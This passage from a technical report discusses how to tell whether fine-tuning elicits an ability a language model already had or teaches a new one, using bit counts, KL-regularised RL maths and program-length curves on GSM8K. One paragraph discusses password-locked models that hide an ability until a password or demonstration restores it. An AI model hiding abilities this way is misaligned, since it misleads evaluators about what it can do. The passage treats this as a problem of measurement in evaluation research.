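*Bits That Count* (2026), the empirical companion to the theory, tested these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It found that a few bits from a single example could often elicit a large share of a model's best performance. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

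The most convincing experiment changed what the model knew beforehand. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, the researchers taught a model multiplication in one notation and then measured its learning on a related task. Because of the earlier training, the model's learning followed the pattern for elicitation instead of the pattern for teaching, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is better evidence than comparing tasks that seem familiar or unfamiliar, because the researchers supplied the prior knowledge themselves.

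The same research suggests a threshold in bits per trained parameter. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 1 bit per parameter or more when a model was learning something new, and at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation. For an adapter with 10,000 parameters, that means 10,000 bits or more for teaching and 100 to 1,000 for elicitation. These figures can help someone choose an adapter's size. They are less useful for classifying an unknown case, because the evaluator would have to train adapters of several sizes to find where performance starts to fall, and the theory does not yet explain why the thresholds have these values.

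Model size also complicates the measurement. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 29 pieces of written reasoning from DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models had small or negative gains. To check whether the large model did better simply because it had more parameters to train, the researchers gave it an adapter with only 0.03% as many trainable parameters, and the model still improved substantially.

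The study concludes that reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. This is plausible because 29 examples could hardly teach mathematics from scratch. But a larger model may also learn new things from fewer examples, and limiting the adapter's size does not remove that advantage. A comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model that lacked the relevant pretraining would be more informative.

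The small models' validation loss improved even though their reasoning scores barely rose or fell. They had become better at predicting the text of the examples but not at solving problems. Excess description length is based on loss, so it could count this learning as absorbed information. Evaluators should therefore report the gain in task score alongside the bits. The score also helps to interpret an excess description length near zero, which could mean that the model already performed well or learned nothing.

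### Behaviours already within reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from what the model could do before training instead of measuring what the training added. They define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget. Elicitation makes some of those behaviours more likely, while creation adds new ones to the set. Without the budget, almost any text would count as accessible, because a language model gives almost every text some probability.

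Their mathematics shows how training can transform a score without creating anything new. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀(y|x) is the original probability of response y to prompt x, R(x,y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response over another by e raised to the difference in their rewards divided by β.

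Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the success rate from 0.1% to 96%. On a test that allows one attempt, this would look like a new ability. If the original success rate were one in a billion, the same multiplication would raise it only to about one in 45,000. In practice it probably wouldn't rise, because the model would be unlikely to produce a correct answer to reward during training.

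Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

| Before training | Example | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces the behaviour reliably | Following a familiar format | Makes it more consistent |
| It produces the behaviour rarely | One correct solution in 1,000 attempts | Makes a rare success common |
| It seldom gets through the steps leading to the behaviour | A long task involving several tools | Needs search, feedback on the steps, or tools to get there |
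| It has no practical way to produce the behaviour | A task that depends on facts it has never seen | Needs new information or a different way of learning |

They treat the first two as elicitation. Supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if the demonstrations come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning can simply make existing successes more frequent, so their account does not match the usual contrast between supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery.

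This suggests a simple test, sampling the original model many times before training it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts and over 99% in 5,000. A lack of successes is weaker evidence, because after 1,000 failures the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The task also needs answers that are hard to guess, because ten random guesses at a four-option question include the correct answer 94% of the time.

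Li and Liu's definition classifies a password-locked model's hidden ability differently depending on what the evaluator's budget covers. Without the password, such a model may almost never solve a problem, however often the evaluator samples it, yet one demonstration can restore its performance. If the budget covers only sampling, the definition would count the restored ability as created, even though the model had it all along. If the budget also covers some training, as Li and Liu's wording allows, the definition would count the ability as already accessible, along with anything else that much training could teach. Li and Liu say that accessible support is a diagnostic concept with no unique way to estimate it. An evaluator who uses it has to state the prompts, the number of samples and any training allowed.

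### Thresholds, mixed cases and proof

No agreed number of bits separates elicitation from teaching, and the number needed depends heavily on the target score. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) uses a different measure, the length of the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or adapter weights, so all three ways of adapting a model can be compared on one scale.

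A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as many. An evaluator could therefore call the adaptation small or large depending on which score they chose. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a single budget and score, so they report the whole curve of score against program length. The lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case.

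The count also depends on which version of the model the evaluator tests. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After its developer post-trained it, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. The post-training data included GSM8K's training examples, which may explain part of the change. A low count for a post-trained model therefore does not show that pretraining alone supplied the ability.

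Most real tasks require some knowledge the model has and some it lacks. A model might have the chemistry knowledge needed for a set of questions but lack one laboratory technique that a tenth of them require. A single total would combine the training needed to elicit the chemistry with the training needed to teach the technique, and could resemble the total for a task where the model had half the knowledge needed for every question. The evaluator should group the questions by the knowledge they require and measure each group separately, with its own training and test examples.

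Even a small number of bits does not prove that the model had the ability before training. Suppose the task is to state a four-digit code that the model has never seen, and the model initially treats all 10,000 codes as equally likely. Encoding the first label takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, and encoding later ones takes almost none if the model learns the code at once. The excess is therefore about 13 bits, less than half of model C's 30, although the training supplied the whole answer. Learning a new rule can take just as few bits when the model already has the parts. For example, a model that represents a and b may need little training to output a XOR b, even if it has never combined them.

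When an ability is too complicated to fit into the few bits that training supplied, the small number of bits is stronger evidence that the model already had much of what it needed. Nobody could write a 545-byte program that understood English word problems and solved most of them without help from a trained model or a large library, so most of what Olmo3-32B needed must already have been in the model. It may have had the complete ability without using it, or it may have had separate reading and arithmetic skills that the adaptation taught it to combine.

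A large number of bits doesn't prove the ability was absent, either, because the learning rate may have been too low or the format unfamiliar. Bit counts, like demonstration counts, therefore need a comparison model. If the suspect model needs 30 bits to reach a given score and the comparison model needs 5,000, the difference is good evidence of prior knowledge. If both need about 30, the task is easy to teach.
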